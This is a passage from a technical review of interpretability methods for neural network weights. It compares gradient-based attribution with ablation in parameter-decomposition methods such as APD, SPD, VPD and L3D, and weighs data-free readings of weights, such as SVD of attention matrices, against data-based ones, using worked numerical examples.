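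A small model's mechanisms can be unknown even when it was trained on a simple task. Christensen and Smith note that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even for toy transformers. The output matrix in the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions is also disputed.

Weights designed by hand would avoid much of this problem. Candidates include the network with 64 circuits and Adler and Shavit's ANDs. A fair test would also include matrices that should suit the SVD, such as a head that copies a few perpendicular directions with clearly different strengths. To test the claim about heads, someone could build two transformers with the same previous-token behaviour, one using a single head and the other spreading it over six. Each method would then have to recover the number of parts and the directions they use, and its results would have to stay the same when its random seed or capacity changes.

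Success on such models would show that a method can find parts of a given kind when they exist, but not that gradient descent builds networks out of those parts. So the methods would still have to make correct predictions about trained models, including what happens when someone edits or removes a part.

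## Whether sensitivity near the trained weights shows what a network uses

Slightly changing a part of a network is a different test from removing it, and the methods differ in whether they use the first to estimate the second. L3D and the curvature methods measure the effects of very small changes to the weights. APD uses a gradient, which also describes small changes, to estimate the effect of removing a part. SPD and VPD scale parts down, sometimes to zero, and run the network again.

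### The case for small changes

Estimating the effects of small changes takes little compute. One backward pass gives the gradient for every weight, and a dot product then gives an estimate for each part. Testing removal takes a separate run for each part, and there are too many combinations to test them all. At a typical position in the language model that VPD decomposed, about 9,770 live subcomponents count as unneeded, so there are roughly $10^{2940}$ ways to switch some off and leave the rest on. Gradients can also take a lot of compute. APD needs one backward pass per output, and that model has 50,277 possible output tokens.

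Gradients have also worked fairly well in attribution patching, which uses them to estimate the effects of activation patching without a separate run for each replacement. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another prompt and reruns the model to see what changes. Chrisman and colleagues cite the success of attribution patching as grounds for L3D. They also cite steering vectors, which are differences between activations that can push a model toward a behaviour even when scaled beyond their original size.

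Two months later, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in the SPD paper that attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance. Both papers apparently cite the same study of attribution patching, by Syed and colleagues. The two readings are compatible if gradients are accurate often enough to be useful but still have enough errors to mislead a method that trains on them. Attribution patching swaps one normal activation for another, which is a milder change than deleting weights, so its success is only indirect evidence about parameter decomposition.

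The conjecture that large models lie in wide basins would help explain why gradients work. If the flat region around the trained weights extends far enough to include the weights with a given part removed, then both a small step towards removing that part and its full removal will leave the output unchanged. But a basin can be wide in most directions and narrow in a few, and a decomposition has to get the narrow directions right too.

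In L3D's experiments, large steps along a subnetwork still changed mainly the relevant outputs. But most of the toy models are easy cases. Chrisman and colleagues point out that the first three are linear apart from the ReLU, so local effects should match large ones until a ReLU switches on or off. Only the squaring model is a real test of whether local effects predict large ones. The result held there too, but that model has no attention layer, and the best-known failure occurs in attention.

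### What parameter linearity assumes

Braun and colleagues state an assumption that APD and its successors share, which they call parameter linearity. Its first half is that the mechanisms $P_c$ add up to the weights. The second half concerns what happens when someone fades out the parts that an input doesn't need. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 for the parts needed on input $x$ and 0 for the others, and let each $\gamma_c(x,t)$ move steadily from 1 to $s_c(x)$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The assumption is that

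$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_c\gamma_c(x,t)\,P_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta^*)$$

for every such path and every $t$. The unneeded parts can fade at different rates, so the paths cover every mixture of them.

This assumption only requires that the parts that aren't needed have no effect on the output. The output can still depend nonlinearly on the needed parts, so the assumption doesn't justify using gradients. To use them, APD must also assume that the slope at the trained weights predicts the effect of removing a part.

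Braun and colleagues say that whether real networks satisfy parameter linearity is an empirical question. They are tentatively optimistic because theoretical constructions for computing in superposition satisfy it, up to an error about as large as the noise that superposition already causes. When they randomly removed components from the 100-function network, the results supported parameter linearity in that network, except for the components that contained a second function.

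### A saturated attention head

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and one part of its weights gives the first position a score that is higher by $s$. The head's attention to the first position is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad \frac{dp}{ds}=p(1-p).$$

With a gap of 10, attention to the first position is 0.99995, and the derivative is 0.000045. Multiplying the derivative by the gap gives a predicted drop of 0.00045 when the part is removed. Removing the part actually makes the two scores equal, so attention falls to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times larger than predicted.

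| Score gap | Attention to the first position | Predicted fall if the gap goes | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.50 |

The gradient estimates the effect well when the gap is small. Beyond a gap of about 1.5, its estimate shrinks as the true effect grows. A method that ranks parts by this estimate will therefore put such heads in the wrong order, ranking the more decisive ones as less important.

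Curvature doesn't help much. If the two attention weights were the model's output probabilities, the Fisher information for the gap would again be $p(1-p)$. The quadratic approximation would then predict that removing the gap produces a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\times0.000045\times10^2\approx0.002$, while the true value is 0.69.

L3D has the same difficulty on an input like this. Chrisman and colleagues hope that comparing each output with many random references will average out irregularities in the loss. But averaging can't remove the factor of 0.000045, because it appears in every gradient for this head's query and key weights, whichever reference they choose. L3D could still learn the right direction from other inputs, where the head's scores are closer together, but it would then wrongly treat that direction as inactive on the inputs where the scores are furthest apart.

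Braun and colleagues suggest integrated gradients as a possible fix, which adds up gradients along a path from the part's absence to its full strength. With a gap of 10, five gradients taken at gaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 give an estimate of 0.499, which is nearly exact. ACC++, the circuit-tracing method for attention heads, uses a similar integral in its importance score. Integrated gradients requires several passes instead of one, and it follows a single path, so it doesn't show what happens under other combinations of removals.

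SPD's random masks detect the part, though less clearly than full removal does. When a mask scales the gap by a random amount between 0 and 1, attention stays above 0.9 in 78% of draws. Attention falls by 0.07 on average, far less than the 0.5 from full removal but about 150 times the gradient's estimate.

### Cancelling parts and spare parts

Removing parts can also give misleading results. In the earlier example, one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5 from it. Removing both is harmless but removing only one isn't, so a test that removes all the suspected parts at once would miss them. A local method based on gradients can do better than this test if the output is linear in the two parts, because APD squares its estimates and gives both parts an attribution of 5.

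Redundant parts can look unneeded even when they are tested by removal, if they are removed one at a time. Suppose two parts of the saturated head each contribute a gap of 10, for a total of 20. Removing either one leaves the attention at 0.99995, but removing both drops it to 0.5. The gradient for each part is also practically zero, so neither test shows that the head needs at least one of them.

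SPD's definition handles this better, but it doesn't give a unique answer. The output is safe if either part has a causal importance of 1. Giving both an importance of 0.5 would also work, since the gap could then never fall below 10. With the exponent of 0.4 that VPD reaches by the end of training, the importance loss is about 1.52 for the even split and 1 when one part has an importance of 1 and the other 0. Training should therefore settle on the second option, even though the intact network draws on both parts equally. Causal importance measures whether the network can do without a part, but "use" can also mean contributing to the result, and a redundant part can contribute without being needed.

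### Why every combination has to work

SPD and VPD require any mixture of the unneeded parts to preserve the output, which rules out the earlier lookup table with one invented part for each training input. Braun and colleagues describe a less extreme and perhaps more tempting version. Its parts are separate expert networks, each good at one of the target network's tasks but unrelated to how that network performs it. One expert is always enough to match the network's performance. A last part absorbs the difference from the original weights, so the sum is exact.

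A weaker test, which only removes all the unneeded parts together, is also easy to pass in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD could get almost perfect outputs from the needed subcomponents alone if they added that goal to the training loss. They leave the goal out because a decomposition can meet it without capturing more of the network's computation.

The stricter test also lets explanations add up. Let $S_1$ be the parts needed on input $x_1$ and $S_2$ the parts needed on $x_2$. If the network tolerates any mixture of unneeded parts, then

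$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{c\in S_1}P_c\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}P_c\Big),$$

and likewise for $x_2$. A researcher can then merge the explanations of two inputs, then of a hundred, and still have a smaller network that behaves correctly on all of them. The lookup table fails here because each invented part interferes with the others' inputs.

#### Which methods would reject a lookup table?

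APD's definition of an inactive part rules it out, but its training doesn't check the definition. Consider the three invented parts $e_ke_k^\top$ from the previous section, which sum to the identity matrix with a correction of $-\tfrac12I$. On the input $e_1$, APD's formula gives the first part an attribution of 0.71 and each of the other three 0.35. With $k=1$, APD keeps the first part, and the output is exactly right. The parts sum to the weights, and the rank penalty is 1, compared with 2 for a single component that contains the whole identity matrix. On these inputs, APD's loss would be lower for the invented parts than for the single component.

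L3D would rule out arbitrary invented weights, because they wouldn't reconstruct the network's gradients. But its loss still allows a lookup table, with one subnetwork for each pair of input and reference, which would reconstruct every gradient perfectly and use only one direction at a time. Limited capacity prevents this, since 100 subnetworks can't store separate gradients for 10,000 texts. Per-example Fisher factorisation relies on a limited number of components in much the same way.

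The SVD, the bilinear eigenvectors and K-FAC avoid memorising individual inputs because a formula determines their parts from the weights and, for K-FAC, the two covariances. But this doesn't show that the network can do without a given part on a given input.

Only SPD and VPD include the stricter test in training, and SPD's version is weak at the scale of language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of language models without adversarial masks, a search could find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

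### How far VPD passes its own test

VPD trains against such masks, with mixed results. Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated it by running a new search on a batch of 128 texts and measuring how far the output moved from the original model's.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of about 8, if the original model's average uncertainty is close to its loss of 2.71. After 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher than that. It gives high probability to the wrong tokens, even though the search changed only what VPD had marked as unneeded.

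A numerical example shows why Bushnaq and colleagues don't require perfect robustness. Suppose a network contains 400 circuits that are inactive on some input, and each adds noise of 0.01 with a random sign. Together they usually add about 0.2, which the network can tolerate. An adversary that removes the 200 or so negative ones raises the total to about 2. Most people would still say the network wasn't using those circuits, and a test that counted them all as needed would make the description much longer for little gain.

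That argument is sound, but it explains less of the table than it might seem to. Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use one set of ablation masks for every text in the batch, to stop it from exploiting noise on single inputs. Masks that do this much damage across 128 texts probably reflect a systematic fault in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that VPD could become substantially more robust.

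Part of the strictness may come from using rank-one subcomponents. If two of them belong to one mechanism, the adversary can remove one and keep the other, even though nobody claimed that they could be removed separately. Grouping them before the search would prevent this. But the search is fairly primitive and follows gradients, so it could miss a harmful mask if a head is saturated. A low divergence after a given number of steps therefore doesn't guarantee that there are no harmful masks.

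Bushnaq and colleagues propose judging how much robustness is enough by the ablations that people would realistically perform. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter in biology texts and hope that everything else stays the same. The mask would be very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, but a systematic fault could easily spoil the edit. This is a sensible standard for editing, but it depends on what people plan to do with the model, so it doesn't directly show what the network uses.

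### Weights the network has never had

Training adjusts all the parts together, so the network was never trained with some of them missing. VPD's masks also give the model different weights at each position in a text. This makes sense if different words need different mechanisms, but gradient descent never produced such a model at any step.

So when ablating a part makes the network fail, the network may have needed that part, or the removal may only have produced activations that later layers can't handle. In the saturated head, removing the gap makes the head average the information from two positions. If the head normally attends to one position or the other, later layers may never have received such an average.

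Bushnaq and colleagues see an advantage in ablating parameters instead of activations, because researchers don't have to choose whether to replace an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. But zero is still a choice of baseline for the weights. Braun and colleagues justify it by treating the zero vector as a mechanism that does nothing. This is reasonable, though a network can respond as strongly to a missing score as to a wrong one.

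Local methods avoid this problem because they only consider weights close to the trained ones. But when small changes to the weights have almost no effect, these methods can't show whether larger changes would.

### Comparing the rankings directly

The experiments on toy models can't show which approach is better. APD and SPD have been applied to several of the same networks, but they differ in the rank of their parts and how they enforce sparsity, as well as in whether they use gradients, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients. Mayner's study held the parts fixed, which is the right design, but it was about how to group them, not which of them an input needs.

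A more direct test would use one model and one fixed set of parts, and rank the parts on each input in several ways. A part $P$ can be scored by the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability, as $|\nabla_\theta\log p\cdot P|$, or by curvature, as $\tfrac12P^\top F(x)P$. Removing $P$ alone gives an actual change in the output, and removing it along with random or adversarial sets of other parts shows whether that change depends on which other parts are removed. For VPD's language model, removing each part alone would take about 10,000 runs per text, which is feasible at 67 million parameters.

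VPD trained its subcomponents so that the network would keep working when some were ablated, so a test using only those would favour ablation. The test should also include singular vectors and K-FAC's pieces. L3D's directions are harder to include because they have no natural size, which leaves unclear how much of each to subtract. Testing a few hand-built heads, some saturated and some with redundant parts, would show which ranking is right where the rankings disagree.

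If most of the disagreements came from saturated heads, a few extra gradients along the path to zero might be enough to fix the local methods. If they appeared throughout the network, a flat direction would be weak evidence that a part is unused, and anyone using L3D or curvature to find circuits would have to check the candidates by removing them.

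## What data adds to the weights

Ablation requires inputs to run the network on, but finding the parts may not. The SVD and the bilinear eigenvectors can be computed from the weights alone, while the other methods need a dataset to find any parts.

Researchers use data to find the parts, label them and test them. A method that avoids data for one of these tasks usually needs it for another.

| Method | Data to find the parts | Data to label them | Data to test them |
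|---|---|---|---|
| APD, SPD, VPD | Inputs at every training step | Inputs on which a part is active | Ablations on chosen inputs |
| L3D | A gradient for each input | Inputs with the largest effects | Weight changes, on toy data |
| Per-example Fisher factorisation | Gradients for each input | Top examples | Weight changes, on top and random examples |
| K-FAC | Two covariances from sample text | Memorised and ordinary text, for whole bands | Recitation and benchmarks |
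| Bilinear eigenvectors | None in shallow models, autoencoder features in deeper ones | None for images, sample text for language | Accuracy and altered images |
| SVD of OV matrices | None | A vocabulary, or phrases and a text encoder | Prompts or images |
| SVD of QK matrices | None | Text on which a signal is strong | Prompts |

Every method tests its parts on data, so the disagreement is about the first two jobs.

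### What weights can show without data

Suppose a language model behaves differently after a secret phrase that never appears in the text researchers use to decompose the model. Nothing in VPD would favour giving this behaviour its own part, because removing the relevant weights never changes the output on that text. An SVD includes those weights regardless, though someone would still have to recognise what they do.

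Pearce and colleagues argue that circuit analysis may work poorly on unfamiliar inputs if it depends on a dataset. Gentile and colleagues object that labelling CLIP's heads from their activations lets biases in the image collection influence the labels. The bilinear digit classifier is probably the best example in favour of reading weights directly, because its eigenvectors revealed a weakness at edge pixels that are almost never on.

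Weights can also provide guarantees. If $W_k$ contains the $k$ largest singular parts of $W$, then

$$\lVert Wx-W_kx\rVert\le\sigma_{k+1}\lVert x\rVert$$

for *every* input $x$. No sample of inputs can establish this, since the next one might be an exception. Pearce and colleagues suggest that similar bounds for bilinear layers could eventually support safety guarantees. For a single layer the bound is easy, but errors can grow as they pass through later layers.

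### When the largest singular value misleads

Take a matrix that stretches one axis by 10 and the other by 1:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the activations average zero on both axes, with a typical size of 0.01 on the first and 1 on the second. The first part then contributes about $10\times0.01=0.1$ to the output, and the second contributes about 1. Keeping only the first part, which has the larger singular value, would lose 99% of the output's average squared length, while keeping only the second would lose 1%.

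An SVD weighted by the activation covariance corrects the order. Let $C=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, as in K-FAC's activation covariance. For any approximation $\hat W$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb E\lVert(W-\hat W)x\rVert^2=\lVert(W-\hat W)\,C^{1/2}\rVert_F^2.$$

*CARE* (2026), which compresses attention layers, uses this identity to argue for measuring errors in a layer's output instead of errors in its weights. To find the best approximation of a given rank, one takes the SVD of $WC^{1/2}$, keeps the largest parts and multiplies by $C^{-1/2}$ to undo the weighting. In the example,

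$$WC^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the second part now comes first.

One drawback of this correction is that different datasets will generally give different parts. Another is that the read directions are no longer perpendicular in the ordinary sense, although their readings are uncorrelated over the data. For the earlier matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$, if the second input is typically a fifth the size of the first and the two are uncorrelated, the read directions are about 53 degrees apart. And if the inputs have no component along some direction, $C$ has no inverse, and the weighted SVD leaves out the weights that read from that direction.

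Plain SVD minimises the worst error over all inputs of a given length, while the weighted version minimises the average error over a dataset. If a new input reached 1 on the first axis, the part that the weighted SVD ranked last would contribute 10. Plain SVD is therefore suited to finding what a network *could* do, and the weighted version to describing what it normally does.

Weighting by activations also can't show whether later layers use the output. K-FAC adds a gradient covariance for that purpose.

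### A large weight that only does harm

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives a real example of the same problem. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer and rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output makes "utions" more likely as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this connection has on the prediction makes the prediction worse. The connection apparently exists because many connections must share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions.

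They then estimated how much each connection changes the model's output distribution, using a Fisher-based measure and about 537 million tokens of text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. But large connections aren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones predicted parts of Chinese characters, which makes sense.

An earlier Transformer Circuits Thread note suggests that a global analysis of weights may depend on whether researchers can ignore such interference. Ignoring most of it seems safe for ordinary text. But while other parts of the model normally outweigh the connection to "utions", they might not on a strange enough prompt. The data that identifies a connection as interference therefore can't rule out that it matters on other inputs.

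### How much of a head's rank real inputs use

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, measured how many terms of the QK matrix's SVD matter on real inputs. They scored each term by

$$\sigma_k\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(u_k\cdot x)\,\mathrm{Var}(v_k\cdot x)},$$

where the variances are across the tokens of an input, averaged over a small sample of inputs. They use variance instead of size because softmax ignores anything that raises every score equally. They then kept the smallest set of terms that made up a chosen share of the total score, without retraining the model.

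Keeping 70% of the total score left an average of 29 of the 64 terms per head in the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model fine-tuned to answer questions. F1 (overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) fell by only 0.16 points on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset. Different inputs can use different terms, so this is compatible with Franco and Crovella's finding that a head often needs only a few terms at a time.

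The same rule did much more damage in other layers. The table shows F1 after truncating four layers at a time. Both columns use terms chosen with SQuAD. NewsQA is a dataset of questions about news articles.

| Layers truncated (counting from zero) | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.01 | 57.95 |
| 0–3 | 77.06 | 51.55 |
| 4–7 | 52.23 | 25.87 |
| 8–11 | 82.85 | 56.25 |

The pattern held on the second dataset, which is modest evidence that the measurement isn't specific to one collection of text. The measurement also needs very little data. On a smaller model, Sanyal and colleagues got the same results with 1 example as with 256.

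One experiment isolated the value of data by comparing a data-based ranking of SVD terms with one based on singular values alone. Truncating layers 4–7 of a RoBERTa model for NewsQA reduced F1 from 70.81 to 59.77 with the data-based ranking and to 20.73 with singular values alone, even though the singular-value ranking kept about ten more terms per head. On an image classifier, the difference was less than one percentage point. Plain SVD's directions may therefore still be useful, but the size of a singular value can be a very poor guide to which directions matter.

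Sanyal and colleagues also say that their score predicts which layers are safe to truncate, but this is less clear. In the image classifier, the rule saved over three times as much computation in the first three layers as in the three they flagged as most redundant, so they can't have flagged layers based only on how many terms the rule discarded.

The score can also undervalue an important term if its query reading barely varies. Suppose $\sigma_k$ is 2, the query reading is always 3, and the key reading is 1 on commas and 0 elsewhere. The term adds 6 to every comma's attention score, but its importance is zero because the query reading never varies. Query subcomponent 316 in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed may be an example, since it is almost always active but helps direct attention to punctuation.

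### Finding a chosen feature by contrast

Data can change the directions as well as their order. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a feature that a person has chosen, such as whether an item is a fruit. They pair each query $q$ with a key $k^+$ that matches it on that feature and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, keeping other features the same where possible. They then compute

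$$\Delta C=\mathbb E[q\,k^{+\top}]-\mathbb E[q\,k^{-\top}].$$

The SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and keys, and the number of large singular values gives the feature's rank.

For example, suppose a head compares two independent features, each equal to 1 or −1, and gives them equal weight. Its QK matrix is the 2 by 2 identity, so plain SVD can't single out either feature. If the keys differ only in the first, the average product of the query's and key's first entries is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for the others, so

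$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The contrast isolates the first feature even though the weights treat both alike.

Lee and colleagues tested this on single attention heads they trained to find the one item in a list of 16 that matched a query on two hidden features. The method recovered each feature's rank when the features together had fewer dimensions than the head. Swapping two items' keys along the recovered directions for both features moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping along the same number of random directions generally moved much less. When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks.

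They also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In Llama heads that pick out items of a requested category, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had a single direction (rank 1). Swapping keys along these five directions moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item from another category. Another test used prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and asked where one of them was. The subspace for an object's place in the list usually had rank 2 or 3, and the subspace for its identity had rank 9 or 10. Changing both moved most of the attention to a different box.

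A feature of rank 9 may not correspond to any single singular vector of the QK matrix, so labelling those vectors one at a time could miss it. But Lee and colleagues didn't compare their directions with a plain SVD of the same heads. Their method also finds only features that someone thought to contrast, and those may not be the model's own units. In the toy heads with enough room, training had split each hidden feature into independent coordinates. The method would miss a hidden trigger for the same reason that VPD does.

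### Labels bring data back in

Parts found without data are often labeled using data. The labels that add the least are lists of tokens from the unembedding matrix, as in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which used singular vectors of OV matrices to study individual heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. These lists need no extra dataset because the unembedding matrix is part of the model, but they can describe a direction only with words in the vocabulary. The CLIP labels also need a phrase list and a text encoder, and the deeper bilinear models need autoencoder features learned from data.

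This weakens the claim that reading weights avoids the gaps in a dataset. If no phrase in the dictionary describes a hidden trigger, the method will label the trigger's direction with the closest available phrases.

A transformer's first layer is an exception because its inputs come directly from a known list of tokens, while deeper layers receive mixtures that nobody can list in advance. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), Kamoda and colleagues used GPT-2 small's first-layer QK matrices to explain how the model combines pieces of words, without running it.

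### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Data-free methods should be tested on inputs outside the training distribution, because the main argument for them concerns those inputs. A researcher would record a prediction based only on the weights, then run the network on such inputs.

Few such tests exist. The closest is probably by Pearce and colleagues, who used a bilinear network's eigenvectors to design adversarial masks. They correctly predicted that certain unusual patterns would make the network misread digits, but the network was tiny and the images were still digits, though altered.

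Other predictions from weights answer different questions. *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites work from 2020 that predicted networks' performance almost perfectly from statistics of their weights ($R^2\ge0.98$), but overall performance doesn't show how a network will handle an unfamiliar input. *Weight Oracles* itself trains language models to read raw weights, with code handling some of the computation. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases when simulating small transformers. However, simulating a network reproduces its outputs without identifying which parts produced them.

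There is also evidence that ordinary data can help predict unfamiliar behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks that several rules could solve perfectly, but the rules gave different answers on new kinds of input. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on the new ones. When the researchers ablated these patterns, some turned out to suppress the rule they predicted, so a pattern that predicts a rule doesn't necessarily explain why the model follows it.

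The same design could be used to test data-free methods. Researchers could try to predict each model's rule from singular vectors, or from eigenvectors in bilinear versions of the models, and compare the success rate with that of predictions from attention patterns. If the predictions from weights were no more accurate, there would be much less reason to avoid data when looking for parts, at least in models this small.
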